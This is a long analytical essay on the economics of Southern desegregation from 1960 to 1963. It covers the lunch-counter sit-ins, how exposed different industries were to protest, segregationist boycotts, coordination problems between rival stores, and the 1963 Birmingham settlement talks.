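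Sit-ins in other cities could change what a store owner expected, because an owner who read about pickets 50 miles away had reason to expect them at his own store. Desegregation itself also spread from city to city. Biggs and Andrews found that, among cities with counters still segregated in mid-August 1960, those near many desegregated cities were about four times as likely to desegregate in the following month as more isolated ones. Good news from nearby stores may have reassured other merchants. Time's *Integration & Profits* reported that merchants in eight desegregated cities, including Nashville and Winston-Salem, had suffered no financial harm. The spread had stopped by the summer of 1961, and Biggs and Andrews don't explain why.

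The economic measures support Luders less. He argued that stores dependent on Black customers, and branches of national companies with reputations to protect, were especially vulnerable. But a city's share of jobs in retail and hospitality made a clear difference in only one of the three analyses, and Biggs and Andrews call the size of that effect implausible. The share of jobs in large national corporations made no clear difference in any of the three.

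This is weaker counterevidence than it sounds. The corporate measure counted workers in the manufacturing plants of the 1,000 largest industrial companies, which is little guide to whether Woolworth's feared pickets in Manhattan. Lunch counters also differed little between cities. In North Carolina, every city in the study had both chain and local counters, with an average of 4.9 counters in cities that had sit-ins and 4.4 in cities that did not. If nearly every city has a vulnerable chain store, testing whether chain stores are more vulnerable requires comparing individual stores rather than cities.

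Some findings have no obvious place in a cost model. Desegregation was less likely where more Black workers held professional and clerical jobs. Biggs and Andrews suggest that teachers were vulnerable to economic pressure from whites, but they have no explanation for a similar result among skilled and semi-skilled manual workers. NAACP membership raised the odds of desegregation as recorded in CORE's lists, even though it did not make sit-ins more likely. Biggs and Andrews think established organizations mattered because someone had to negotiate with the merchants, which Luders's inequality does not account for.

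The study also leaves the central claim partly untested. If Luders is right, a sit-in should achieve most where disruption costs and concession costs are close. The main analyses estimate a single multiplier for sit-ins in all cities, so they don't show whether it was smaller where white opposition was stronger.

### The argument over whether protest matters

These results bear on a wider dispute over whether social movements change policy. As Biggs and Andrews summarize it, Burstein and Sausner argue that collective action cannot affect policy "because there is so little of it," and that parties and public opinion matter far more. Giugni reached a similar conclusion from ecology, antinuclear and peace protests, describing movements as minorities with little power. Amenta goes further, calling mass disruption "frequently counterproductive" for winning policy concessions. Most studies that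 relate protest in a country or state to later legislation have found no direct effect.

The sit-ins are a clear counterexample to the claim that protest is always too small to matter. Within ten weeks they reached a fifth of the cities in the study, and in each city they targeted a handful of stores. National studies may miss such effects because they combine protests across large areas. A demonstration in one legislator's district might change that legislator's vote without changing the total.

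But Biggs and Andrews are careful about how far their finding extends. The students targeted businesses rather than politicians. The stores were downtown, where everyone could see the protest, and they already depended partly on Black customers. The sit-ins also came in a wave, and isolated campaigns might have had less leverage. Biggs and Andrews expect disruption to achieve less when few people see it and when the target does not depend on the movement's supporters. Many of the protests that skeptics studied probably fall into that category, since peace marchers rarely provide much of what a government depends on. Pressure on local businesses can still affect a government indirectly, as Andrews and Gaby argue it did the Kennedy administration.

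Amenta's warning that disruption can provoke a public backlash is harder to dismiss. McAdam and Su found that large, disruptive demonstrations against the Vietnam War drew attention in Congress but reduced pro-peace votes there. In Tallahassee, state officials and some Black leaders urged students to stop their sit-ins because they feared the protests would help Farris Bryant, a segregationist candidate for governor. The students suspended the protests, but Bryant still won.

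Backlash also affects stores and politicians differently. A white voter angered by pickets could reward a governor for holding out against them, but if the same anger kept her away from downtown, Woolworth's lost her business until the pickets left.

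## Why some Southern industries were more exposed than others

The Greensboro protests cut Woolworth's sales by a fifth but presumably cost the tobacco growers outside the city almost nothing. The growers had no lunch counters for students to occupy and no local shoppers to lose. Luders calls such differences between industries sectoral variation, and he thinks they affect a movement's overall chances against business. Biggs and Andrews report that he counted downtown businesses, stores dependent on Black customers, and branches of national companies among the most exposed, and farms and factories among the less exposed.

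The table below extends this comparison to eight kinds of business. The ratings are rough judgments, not Luders's own measurements, and each applies only to the demand listed beside it.

| Business | Demand | Disruption cost | Concession cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown stores | Seats at the lunch counter | High | Low to moderate |
| National chains | Seats in every Southern branch | High | Low to moderate |
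| Theaters | Open seating | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hotels | Rooms for Black guests | Low to moderate | Moderate, but low in convention cities |
| Whites-only restaurants | Tables for Black diners | Low to moderate | High |
| Banks and property developers | Support for a settlement | Low in quiet times, high during unrest | Low |
| Manufacturers selling to distant markets | Black workers in white jobs | Low | High |
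| Planters | Higher wages and voting rights | Low | High |

### Stores and chains

Downtown stores were vulnerable to protest because they sold to Black shoppers and could not move. A picket line at one store could keep shoppers away from the whole street. If shoppers left downtown for good, store owners who owned their buildings would also see those buildings lose value.

These stores usually lost little by conceding. In *Integration Impact*, Tanner (1963) surveyed businesses across the South for the *Wall Street Journal*. He interviewed Fred Harvey, the Nashville store owner who had feared losing business when he turned down James Lawson. After Harvey desegregated his lunch counters in 1960, customers closed 13 of the store's 60,000 charge accounts. That figure doesn't count customers who kept their accounts but bought less, but Harvey called white shoppers' indifference the greatest surprise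 he had ever had.

Owners had some reason to fear losing white shoppers to segregated competitors. When most lunch counters in Huntsville, Alabama, were desegregated in response to sit-ins in July 1962, the manager of three Walgreen drugstores kept his counters segregated. At one of the stores, in a shopping center where his competitors had desegregated, lunch-counter sales rose 12 percent for the year. The gain disappeared the following year because, he said, people had forgotten his stand. His competitors' losses were probably just as short-lived.

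The Huntsville case fits poorly with the idea that a national name made a store give in, because Walgreen was a national chain. One explanation is that pickets in the North hurt the company, while a branch manager, like the one who stalled in Greensboro, was responsible mainly for local sales. A national name could also raise the concession cost. According to Biggs and Andrews, the managers of Woolworth's and Kress in Austin, Texas, would not desegregate unless local stores joined them, because they feared being singled out as "Yankee Merchants."

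### Theaters, hotels and restaurants

Many Southern theaters sold tickets to Black customers but seated them apart from whites, so the theaters could lose sales in a boycott. Their owners also had reason to fear open seating, because cinema earnings in Washington, DC, fell after the city enforced its ban on segregation.

A hotel that had never admitted Black guests had no Black trade to lose, but the amount of business it risked losing by admitting them varied widely. Tanner found that a 120-room Atlanta hotel lost 15 percent of its business when it desegregated but had nearly recovered a year later. At a 32-unit motel in Ormond Beach, Florida, business fell by about half at first, although new Black guests soon made up much of the loss. The major hotels in Dallas integrated in the summer of 1962, and a check of the 35 largest found no business lost as a result.

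Few Black customers came to the newly desegregated hotels and restaurants. The largest hotel in Knoxville, Tennessee, received three Black families and two couples in more than a month. In *Statement by Ivan Allen, Jr., Mayor of Atlanta* (1963), Allen told a Senate committee that one of Atlanta's best restaurants had served 16 Black diners in its first week of integration. White customers who had feared an influx of Black customers would have noticed little change.

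Restaurants had more to fear from desegregating than large hotels did. A restaurant relied on local regulars who could eat somewhere else the next day, while many hotel guests came from other cities and some from outside the South. A hotel could therefore gain outside customers by desegregating, but a neighborhood restaurant could hardly expect to.

### Banks, developers and outside money

Banks had little to concede in a dispute over lunch counters. Allen pointed out that a Black resident could deposit his earnings or borrow money on Main Street like any other customer, and met different treatment only when he reached the restaurant or hotel. But banks lent against downtown property, and developers needed tenants and new employers to keep arriving. Long unrest threatened both, so they had good reason to press merchants to settle. Most of the concession cost would fall on the merchants. (A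 demand that the bank hire Black tellers would have been another matter.)

Southern states badly wanted outside investment. In June 1956, according to Facing South's *Y'all Come on Down* (1986), the South Carolina legislature held a special session, at a cost of $30,000, to change the law on foreign-owned property so that Bowater, an English paper company, could build at Rock Hill. The state also exempted Bowater from recent pollution rules. Once a state had put public money into a plant, it found it hard to refuse the company's next request, although states had hoped that subsidies would give them leverage over companies.

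Bowater was willing to invest in a segregated state, so segregation by itself did not necessarily frighten investors. Unrest probably frightened them more. This would explain why bankers and developers tolerated segregation for decades and then wanted a quick settlement once protests began. It also fits Gavin Wright's account of the boom that followed. History News Network's *Review of Gavin Wright's "Sharing the Prize"* quotes him as saying that settling the worst racial disputes let political and business leaders "resume their pro-growth agenda."

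Segregation created some practical problems for companies expanding into the South. In *Statement of Attorney General Robert F. Kennedy Before the House Committee* (1963), Kennedy argued that companies were opening plants and offices far from home, and that restrictions on their employees made this harder. He was promoting a civil rights bill and gave no figures.

Plants that a city lost are hard to count, because a company that builds elsewhere rarely has to explain why. Convention bookings are better documented, and in Atlanta they show how outside money affected business leaders. On June 13, 1963, Tanner reports, 14 Atlanta hotels announced that they would accept Black guests who came with conventions. Within a day, the city's convention bureau had secured meetings by three organizations for 1964 and 1965, with 3,000 delegates in all. The bureau's executive vice president estimated that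 the decision opened up 40 percent of the convention market, which Atlanta had previously been unable to approach. Dallas also gained business, and its convention manager thought that integration had probably added $8 million to $10 million in future bookings that year.

These estimates came from people whose job was to promote their cities, but the details of the Atlanta decision support them. The hotels agreed to admit Black convention delegates, and Allen confirmed six weeks later that the plan covered nobody else. Hotels could still turn away a Black family driving through Atlanta. They had conceded almost exactly what would bring in convention business, so a change of heart probably doesn't explain the decision.

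Convention money explains the hotels' decision to desegregate better than its timing. Atlanta had been losing conventions before 1963, and Allen's years of meetings with hotel owners had failed. According to Andrews and Gaby, protests spread across the South that spring, and on June 4 about 100 hotel, restaurant and theater owners met President Kennedy and Vice President Johnson. In notes for the meeting, an assistant attorney general warned that further protest was "inevitable." Kennedy called for a civil rights law on June 11, two days before the hotels' announcement. Most likely, convention money made desegregation attractive, and the protests and federal pressure persuaded owners to stop putting it off.

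In Luders's terms, the bookings mainly reduced the hotels' concession cost, because segregation was driving these conventions away whether or not anyone picketed.

### Factories and plantations

A boycott posed little threat to a mill that sold cloth to garment makers in other states. Its buyers never saw a picket line, and a shopper in Chicago could not tell which mill had made the cloth in her shirt. Makers of well-known consumer goods were more exposed. Federal contractors were too, because President Kennedy ordered them in 1961 to take "affirmative action" toward fair employment.

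The movement's demands could also cost a factory more than they cost a store. A lunch counter that desegregated might lose white diners for only a few months, but a factory that raised Black workers' pay to match white wages took on a lasting expense. For example, a sawmill that gave 40 Black workers a raise of $10 a week would spend an extra $20,800 a year for as long as it employed them.

This reasoning fits only employers who relied on cheap Black labor, and textiles, the South's largest industry, mostly did not. Wright describes textile mills as an extreme case because they had kept Black workers out of almost all machine-tending jobs since the Civil War. Opening those jobs would have given a mill owner more workers to choose from and might even have lowered his wage bill. His concession cost could still be high, but the reason was probably that he feared trouble with his white workers,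 not that he depended on cheap Black labor.

Employment changed more slowly than public accommodations. An internal Justice Department memo of March 1963, which Wright quotes, described the numerical gains from the administration's fair-employment programs as "slight." Two months later, the department counted more than 200 cities with at least one desegregated lunch counter. But factories had also faced less protest, which may partly explain why they held out. Andrews and Gaby report that the department recorded 978 demonstrations between May 20 and August 8, 1963, and that the vast majority targeted public accommodations. But activists probably preferred stores partly because stores were easier to hurt.

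Planters were even harder to pressure. They sold cotton or tobacco in large markets where buyers had no reason to care which farm had grown it. Many of their workers were sharecroppers, who often lived on a planter's land and farmed it in return for part of the crop. A strike at harvest time could have done serious damage to a planter, but striking was dangerous for sharecroppers because the planter could evict them.

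Higher wages would have cut into a planter's income. Voting rights were also an indirect threat, because officials who needed Black votes might not take his side in disputes over debts or pay. Many planters therefore had a reason to oppose the movement even when nobody was protesting against them.

### The order of change in 1963

The Justice Department's May 1963 figures provide a rough test of how much exposure mattered. Biggs and Andrews report that the department tracked 560 cities in the early 1960s, and the last column is based on the assumption that the May figures cover all of them.

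| Business | Cities with at least one desegregated | Share of 560 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch counters | 204 | 36% |
| Hotels or motels | 163 | 29% |
| Restaurants | 141 | 25% |
| Theaters | 109 | 19% |

Differences in exposure explain well why lunch counters led in desegregation. They also plausibly explain why hotels came before restaurants, since hotels could win convention business. It is harder to explain why theaters came last, because those that already sold tickets to Black customers had business to lose.

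The puzzle may come from how the department counted. The department listed a city once a single business of a given kind had desegregated, so a city was more likely to be listed for the kinds of business it had many of. If every business had a 5 percent chance of desegregating, independently of the others, a city with 30 restaurants would have a 79 percent chance of having at least one desegregated restaurant, while a city with two theaters would have only a 10 percent chance of having at least one desegregated theater. Real businesses often acted together, which would shrink this gap, but theaters may well have been no more resistant to desegregation than restaurants.

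The same correction makes restaurants look more resistant. They were plentiful, yet three-quarters of the cities had no desegregated restaurants. Even in Atlanta, where more than 30 leading restaurants desegregated in June 1963, Allen acknowledged that these were a small percentage of the city's hundreds of places to eat. This fits the view that protest could do little harm to whites-only restaurants, which had much to fear from conceding.

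The May figures also cannot show which business changed first within a city. In Atlanta, lunch counters desegregated in October 1961 and the downtown theaters in March 1962, more than a year before the hotels and restaurants. The order may have depended partly on when each trade negotiated, because Allen avoided a general committee and had the owners in each trade meet Black leaders separately when a dispute arose.

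In Fayetteville, North Carolina, different industries desegregated at almost the same time. Andrews and Gaby describe how protesters targeted businesses throughout downtown in May and June 1963 and reached an agreement with the mayor's committee in July. By October, four theaters and most restaurants and hotels had desegregated. These businesses had different amounts to lose, but the broad campaign and citywide agreement seem to have mattered more than those differences.

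Hotels were the second industry to change, perhaps because room prices and limits on who could stay kept the number of Black guests small. If objections to close contact between the races had determined the order, hotels should have been among the last, because guests slept and sometimes swam there.

Differences between industries don't explain why some cities changed and others didn't. By the end of 1963, the department had found progress in 69 percent of Southern cities and none in the rest. Many of the cities without progress must also have had variety stores, hotels and theaters with much the same weaknesses as those elsewhere.

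## Opponents who punish firms for conceding

Cities with similar stores could differ in how white residents treated a merchant who integrated. This would help explain Biggs and Andrews's finding that desegregation was less likely where white racial organizations were active.

Desegregating a lunch counter in itself cost a store almost nothing, because the store already had the stools, the cooks and the Black shoppers. Nearly all of the concession cost came from how other people might react, so a merchant deciding whether to concede was mostly trying to predict what other white Southerners would do.

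### What merchants expected

In late 1959, the Nashville owners Harvey and Sloan turned James Lawson down because they feared losing business. The chairman of Greensboro's settlement committee said merchants there expected enough diners to move to the city's segregated restaurants "to cause a presently profitable food department to operate at a loss." Cook and colleagues take the quotation from Wright's history of the period.

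Losing a fairly small share of its customers might have been enough to wipe out a lunch counter's profit. Suppose a food department keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for ingredients and spends 35 cents on fixed wages and rent. Losing an eighth of its sales would erase its profit. But a department store could tolerate an unprofitable lunch counter if its other departments did well, so the fear of losing the counter's profit was by itself a poor reason to endure a boycott of the whole store.

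The Greensboro owner who predicted "a kind of ghetto" feared that white shoppers would abandon the whole district. Wright notes that merchants worried both about their own firms and about downtown as a whole. The two fears call for different remedies. A restaurant no longer risks losing diners to the segregated restaurant across the street once that one integrates too. But if diners would go to the suburbs instead, an agreement among downtown merchants to integrate doesn't help, and it might even make them leave sooner.

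Business owners worried about how white customers would react even when nobody had organized those customers. Cook and colleagues mention that the Sevilla-Biltmore Hotel in Havana at first accepted guests of both races but had introduced segregation by 1947 to attract white American tourists. In Dickinson, North Dakota, a resident told the publisher of the *Green Books* that several businesses were glad to serve Black customers but did not want to advertise it because some of their regulars were prejudiced.

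### The Citizens' Councils and their boycotts

Segregationists in the South formed the first Citizens' Council in Indianola, Mississippi, two months after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954. Bunk's *The Overlooked Origins of the War on Bud Light* describes how the Councils spread across the region and tried to preserve white supremacy through economic pressure. According to the King Institute's *White Citizens' Councils (WCC)*, they drew more middle- and upper-class members than the Ku Klux Klan but also used violence and intimidation. The mayor of Montgomery joined in January 1956, a month into the bus boycott. A merchant's banker or landlord might also belong, which presumably made a Council's disapproval more worrying than its size alone would suggest.

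The best-documented boycott began in late 1955, after the Falstaff Brewing Corporation of St. Louis paid $500 for an NAACP life membership for one of its Black salesmen, thinking it would help him with Black customers. Time's *The South* reports that the *White Sentinel*, a segregationist paper, printed a photograph of a Falstaff vice president, Karl Vollmer, handing over the money, and told readers that Falstaff drinkers were aiding integration. Copies circulated in the Mississippi Delta, and the company's sales there fell. Vollmer flew to Jackson and announced that no Falstaff officer had ever commented on the NAACP's principles. Officials of the Jackson Citizens' Council then declared the company innocent, and sales recovered. Some Black drinkers in Memphis, angered by Vollmer's explanation, switched to other brands.

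The segregationists made the demands in this dispute, and Luders's table works just as well for them. Falstaff was an accommodator because it was losing sales across the Delta and the Council would settle for a trip to Jackson and a public statement. Memphis drinkers, however, made the concession cost of the statement somewhat higher than Vollmer had probably expected.

Ford could not escape as easily, because segregationists blamed it for civil rights spending by the Fund for the Republic, a foundation the company did not control. In 1956, a segregationist leader from Louisiana told two reporters that unless dealers stopped Ford's contributions, "there isn't going to be a damn Ford sold in the South." An Alabama dealer told Time that his sales had fallen by half and blamed the boycott for part of the drop. He said people just smiled at him when he denied the charge against Ford. Another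 dealer, in Selma, complained that white criticism hurt and that he had no Black customers to fall back on.

Philip Morris faced a boycott partly because it employed Black salesmen and partly because of a false rumor that it had given money to the NAACP. SourceWatch's *Boycotts against the tobacco industry* dates the campaign to 1956–1958 and describes it as small and short of money and support, although the Klan endorsed it.

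These cases show that the threat was real, but they are weak evidence that a store would suffer for integrating. Segregationists punished national brands for donations, for hiring Black salesmen or for sponsoring television shows with interracial casts. Most of the boycotts spread by word of mouth, and some faded almost as soon as they started. Beer and cigarettes are also unusually easy to boycott, because the customer only has to ask for another brand. Giving up the best department store in town takes more effort, and a merchant who judged his risk by Falstaff's experience would probably have overestimated it.

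He would also have had trouble finding out how much these companies had lost, because most were reluctant to discuss it. The manager of Birmingham's Coca-Cola bottling plant said he could tell Time a great deal but would rather not. Keeping quiet may have spared a company further attention, but it also left other businesses to guess at its losses.

Black customers could threaten firms in the same way. Gulf Life Insurance, a Florida company that did about $6 million of business a year with Black customers, dropped one of its directors after he filed to run for governor as a segregationist and the company faced a possible boycott. A firm that sold to both sides could lose business whether or not it conceded. In 2023, for example, Bud Light sent a promotional can to a transgender influencer. According to Fortune's *The Trolling of Corporate America* (2023), the brand lost nearly $400 million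 in sales within weeks of a right-wing boycott, and its response then angered LGBTQ people.

### Officials and mobs

Some opponents could punish a business without persuading any customers to leave. Biggs and Andrews report that in Albany, Georgia, local businesses tried to concede, but the city commission blocked them.

Violence had a similar effect. In July 1964, a few days after the Civil Rights Act became law, Silas McGhee went to integrate the Leflore Theatre in Greenwood, Mississippi. SNCC Digital Gateway's *McGhee Family* recounts that he and his brothers Jake and Clarence kept going back, and that white residents repeatedly chased and attacked them. Silas survived a kidnapping and, on another occasion, a shooting. Cinema Treasures' *Leflore Theatre*, a user-written page, says more than 200 people gathered against Black patrons on July 26.

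The theater had only sold a ticket, and the law was on its side. But a mob outside will keep most people away, including white customers who don't mind integrated seating. A violent minority can therefore impose a high concession cost even where the average customer is indifferent to integration. According to Wright, most of the well-publicized resistance to the new law occurred in smaller towns and rural areas that had not seen sit-ins, so what merchants learned in Nashville or Atlanta may have been of little use in Greenwood.

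### Why the forecasts were wrong

Wright reports that merchant groups in most of the larger cities had settled with protesters by the summer of 1963 and found the white reaction mild. History News Network quotes a manager who said he would have supported desegregation "right from the start" had he known how easy it would be. According to a Jotwell review of Wright's book, department store profits rose.

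There are at least three ways to explain the gap between forecast and outcome. Merchants may have misjudged their customers, white attitudes may have changed, or stores may have protected one another by integrating together. To see how these differ, let q be the share of a store's white trade that comes from people who would rather eat at a segregated counter, and let a be the fraction of that trade that actually goes elsewhere. The store then loses

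q × a

of its white trade. If merchants were simply mistaken, q was lower than they thought all along. If attitudes changed, q fell. If stores protected one another, a fell, because unhappy customers had fewer segregated places to go.

The owner of the invented variety store feared losing a fifth of his white trade for a year, at a cost of $31,200. He might have reached that figure by assuming that q was 40 percent and a was one half. If he integrated and lost only a twentieth, or $7,800, he could not tell from his accounts whether q was really 10 percent, or whether q was 40 percent, as he thought, and only an eighth of those customers found somewhere else they liked.

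Nashville helps to separate the explanations because the stores integrated so soon after Harvey's refusal. Six stores integrated their counters in May 1960, about half a year after Harvey had refused Lawson, and Harvey then lost almost none of his charge accounts. White attitudes are unlikely to have changed much in six months. Acting together must have helped the stores, and acting quietly probably did too. Biggs and Andrews note that the stores began on a trial basis with no press coverage beforehand, which gave opponents little chance to organize. Even so, the agreement covered only six stores, and a white diner who objected strongly enough could have eaten elsewhere. Harvey had most likely overestimated how much his customers cared.

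But his forecast may have been less wrong than it looks. In 1959, a white shopper would have compared an integrated counter with a peaceful segregated one. By May 1960, the alternative was pickets, arrests and half-empty streets, and some shoppers may have accepted integration because it would end the protests. Nobody knows what would have happened if Harvey had agreed the first time he was asked.

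Some white customers left integrated lunch counters when they could, and they briefly raised lunch sales at the segregated drugstore in Huntsville. By 1963, changing attitudes may have mattered more, since many white Southerners had seen that integrating lunch counters did no harm. Wright describes this process as collective learning.

Southern retail sales grew after 1964, but this is weaker evidence than it appears that merchants had been wrong to fear integrating. Cook and colleagues note that the ban on segregation covered every business, so white customers could not switch to a segregated competitor. Merchants who had feared integrating alone therefore never learned whether doing so would have lost them customers.

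### What the *Green Books* add

The *Green Books* suggest that white customers' preferences did more to deter businesses from serving Black customers equally than the merchants' relief implies. Cook and colleagues recorded the listings in 21 editions of the guide by hand and traced businesses from year to year. They then used the Census of Business to calculate the share of each county's hotels, restaurants and gas stations that served Black customers on equal terms.

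Businesses had fewer white customers to lose where the war killed more white men. Yet 10 percent more white deaths led to only 0.65 percent more nondiscriminatory businesses. Cook and colleagues also estimated the effect of a 10 percent rise in the Black share of the population. To check these estimates, they repeated them using Black migration to the Northeast, Midwest and West instead of the war deaths. The table gives the resulting rise in the share of businesses that served Black customers.

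| Business | Estimate from war deaths | Estimate from migration |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 2.2% | 5.7% |
| Restaurants | 0.6% | 10% |
| Gas stations | 0.2% | 0.6% |

They calculate from the war deaths that the country would have needed several world wars before even a quarter of an area's businesses served everyone equally. The migration estimates are larger, and far larger for restaurants. This may be because owners outside the South had less to fear from their white customers. Black migrants may also have opened their own restaurants, since the guides listed many Black-owned businesses.

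The guides would have missed businesses that served Black customers without advertising it, like those in Dickinson, and the analysis stops at 1955, just before the boycotts of Ford and Falstaff. More fundamentally, the listings record only what owners did, and an owner who believed his white customers would leave would turn Black customers away whether or not he was right. The small estimates are therefore equally consistent with strong prejudice among customers and exaggerated fear among owners. Cook and colleagues allow that owners' beliefs may have been false.

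Gil and Marion's work on Washington's cinemas is better evidence on this point because they measured profits, which fell. White moviegoers could not switch to a segregated cinema in the city, because the ban on segregation applied there too. They could still go to the suburbs or stay at home, which is closer to what the Greensboro owner had feared for his district. White customers' objections seem to have been real but too weak in most downtown stores to outweigh the convenience of shopping there.

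### Weakening the threat

A movement can therefore win without becoming stronger if it makes businesses less afraid of its opponents. Suppose the variety store's owner now expects to lose $7,800 if he concedes, from white customers who stop shopping there on their own. He also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the local Citizens' Council will organize a boycott that would cost him another $40,000. His expected concession cost is $7,800 + 0.5 × $40,000, or $27,800. The students' protest costs him $1,400 a week, so they have to convince him that it will last about 20 weeks. If he expects it to last only ten, they can still win by persuading him that the chance of a Council boycott is below about 15 percent.

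The second task may well be easier. Segregationist leaders needed thousands of white shoppers to put up with inconvenience for months, and they often complained that other whites would not rally. Every store that integrated without trouble made their threat less believable to the next owner. It also helped when rival stores settled together, because a Council would then have had to punish all of them at once. The Memphis beer drinkers showed that Black customers could make it more costly for firms to appease segregationists.

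None of this would have helped the Leflore Theatre much. Its opponents needed only a crowd willing to use violence, not the cooperation of thousands of shoppers, and protecting the theater from that crowd was the job of the police.

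## Birmingham in 1963 and settlements that rivals make together

Much of the merchants' fear of integrating was a fear of doing so before their competitors. Rival stores could avoid that risk by integrating at the same time, but only if each trusted the others to go through with it.

### The problem of moving first

Suppose protesters boycott two rival department stores downtown. For simplicity, assume neither store wins Black shoppers from the other. While both stay segregated, the boycott costs each store $20,000 in earnings over the season. If one integrates alone, it loses $30,000 in earnings from white shoppers, of which $25,000 goes to its rival and $5,000 leaves downtown. The protesters then picket only the segregated store, which doubles its boycott losses to $40,000. That store earns $25,000 from its new white customers, so it ends up $15,000 worse off than before the protest. If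 both integrate together, each loses only the $5,000 that leaves downtown.

| | Store B stays segregated | Store B integrates |
|---|---|---|
| **Store A stays segregated** | A loses $20,000, B loses $20,000 | A loses $15,000, B loses $30,000 |
| **Store A integrates** | A loses $30,000, B loses $15,000 | A loses $5,000, B loses $5,000 |

If A's owner trusts B's owner to integrate, he will integrate too, because he loses $5,000 by integrating and $15,000 by holding out. If he expects B to stay segregated, he will stay segregated too, because he loses $20,000 that way and $30,000 by integrating alone. Both owners might therefore endure the boycott for months even though both would rather integrate together.

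The trust doesn't have to be complete. Let p be the chance, in A's mind, that B will integrate. A expects to lose

5,000p + 30,000(1 − p)

by integrating and

15,000p + 20,000(1 − p)

by holding out. Integrating is cheaper when p is above one half.

In some cases no amount of trust would be enough. Suppose the protesters had not turned on the holdout, so that its boycott losses stayed at $20,000. It would then finish the season $5,000 ahead by letting its rival integrate alone. Each owner would do better by staying segregated whatever the other did, and both would end up losing $20,000 when they could have lost $5,000. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In general, let H be what the boycott costs a lone holdout, G the white trade it picks up from its rival, and S what each store loses if both integrate. A store that trusts its rival will join it when

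H − G > S

The movement has considerable control over H because it chooses where to send its pickets. G was real for the segregated drugstore in Huntsville, but it soon disappeared.

In a collective settlement, rival firms make the same concession at the same time. In the example, this cuts each owner's concession cost from $30,000 to $5,000 without changing any customer's mind. According to Biggs and Andrews, arranging one usually required a formal committee. The chain managers in Austin were holding out for such a settlement, and Nashville's six stores had carried one out without advance publicity. In Durham, North Carolina, nine establishments desegregated after local business and political leaders pressed them to.

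### Birmingham's first agreement

Merchants in Birmingham, Alabama, reached two collective settlements with the movement, and the first lasted only days.

The 1963 campaign in Birmingham grew out of a boycott that students began in March 1962. Frank Dukes, a 31-year-old Korean War veteran who led the student body at Miles College, organized a committee that asked for desegregated public buildings, Black police officers and Black salesclerks. The students called the boycott a "selective buying campaign" because state law prohibited boycotts (Kelly, 2023, *1963 retail boycott leveraged change in Birmingham, Alabama*). At its peak, an estimated 85 to 90 percent of Black residents took some part, and Easter sales at the downtown stores were 12 percent lower than the year before. One white merchant told *Time* not to ask how effective the boycott was: "Just tell us how the hell to get out of it."

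The 12 percent drop is smaller than you would expect from these participation figures. Richard Pizitz, whose family owned one of the two big local department stores, recalled that Black customers provided nearly a third of its revenue. If that were true of every store and 85 percent of Black shoppers had stopped buying, sales would have fallen about 28 percent. Either Pizitz's store depended on Black shoppers more than most did, or many supporters of the boycott still bought some things downtown.

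The merchants were hurting financially but still would not concede. They told the students that they were afraid of Eugene "Bull" Connor, the elected commissioner who ran the police and fire departments. They said that if they took down their "White" and "Colored" signs, Connor would send inspectors to find building violations and close the stores until the owners had paid for repairs.

That September, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference was due to hold its annual meeting in Birmingham. Fred Shuttlesworth, the minister who led the local movement, hinted that Martin Luther King would use the occasion for the largest demonstrations the city had seen. *Setting the stage* (Kelly, 2023) describes how Sidney Smyer, a real estate executive and the city's most influential business leader, then got the Chamber of Commerce to form the Senior Citizens Committee, a group of senior business figures.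 After two meetings with Black leaders, the merchants agreed to quietly paint over or remove their signs. Shuttlesworth promised to keep the deal secret and not to ask King to demonstrate.

Both sides kept their word through the conference. Less than a week later, Connor's inspectors visited every store that had desegregated, cited the owners for trivial violations and threatened to close their stores. The signs went back up. Shuttlesworth announced new protests, and the committee accused him of bad faith and broke off the talks.

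The merchants had all conceded together, so none had lost customers to a rival, which solved the problem in the payoff table. But conceding together protects a store only from punishments that depend on it conceding alone. Connor could send an inspector to every store on the street, and the concession was so visible that he knew exactly which ones to visit.

### Two city governments and a boycott

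Smyer and the Chamber of Commerce were meanwhile trying to remove Connor by abolishing his job. In November 1962, voters replaced the three-member city commission with a mayor and nine council members. Connor ran for mayor the following spring and lost to Albert Boutwell, a more moderate segregationist. The old commissioners refused to leave until a court ruled on their terms of office, so Birmingham had two governments for 37 days. The lawyer David Vann had organized the petition for the referendum. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Eyes on the Prize; Interview with David Vann*, he says that on Tuesdays the commission met, governed the city and marched out, and then the council marched in and did the same.

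King's campaign took place almost entirely in those weeks. *Birmingham Campaign*, an entry in the online city encyclopedia Bhamwiki, attributes the campaign's focus to King's failure in Albany, Georgia, where protesters had attacked segregation throughout the city at once. In Birmingham, protesters concentrated on downtown merchants and a few other concrete goals, and they timed a new boycott for the Easter season.

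Pizitz remembered another steep fall in trade from Black customers, and this time many white shoppers also stayed away to avoid the "disturbances." The historian Kevin Young estimates that Birmingham businesses lost millions of dollars over five weeks.

The merchants asked the banks and big corporations to join them in the concession, without success. Pizitz told a leading banker that the stores had decided to settle and asked him to hire Black tellers on the day the stores hired Black salespeople. The banker answered, "Richard, this is a retailer problem. It's not our problem." U.S. Steel, which employed about 40,000 people in the city, also refused. Neither the banks nor U.S. Steel competed with the department stores for shoppers, so their refusal took no sales from the merchants. But the merchants would have been less conspicuous in a larger group, and segregationists would have found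 it much harder to boycott the city's main employer and its banks as well.

In early May, schoolchildren joined the marches, and Connor's men turned police dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators. On May 6, according to the journalist Barnett Wright, nearly 800 people marched from a church to jail, and police arrested more than 200 others on picket lines downtown. The next day, the movement's leaders sent masses of demonstrators into the business district, where shoppers of both races had already stopped going to many stores. Smyer called the white business leadership to an emergency meeting.

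In a speech recorded in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Birmingham*, King half-jokingly described how demonstrators had changed the minds of business leaders meeting downtown. Before lunch, he said, the businessmen were talking of martial law, but they went out, found the sidewalks full of singing demonstrators and came back ready to grant "point one." The New Republic's *Celebrating Dr. King's Birthday* gives a similar account, but it also relies on King, who had the story from someone he would not name. Vann, who was in the talks, recalled pressure from the sheriff, who told the businessmen that the jails were full and that he would have to hold the next prisoners behind barbed wire in an open field, in view of national television.

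### How the two sides reached a deal

By Vann's account, the negotiations began when a vice president of Sears, which had a store downtown, asked him to form a white committee to meet a Black one. Burke Marshall, the assistant attorney general whom the Kennedy administration had sent to mediate, sat in, as did an aide to the new mayor.

The negotiators' first problem was that the businessmen could not deliver much of what the movement wanted. The city ran the schools, parks and police, and it had two governments. Vann recalled that Black leaders therefore shifted their public demands toward signs, dressing rooms and jobs in the stores. The white merchants went through their payrolls. One pointed out that his chief tailor, a Black man, had worked with white customers for years and could start selling to them without drawing much attention. Vann eventually had seven stores that could promote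 or hire someone soon.

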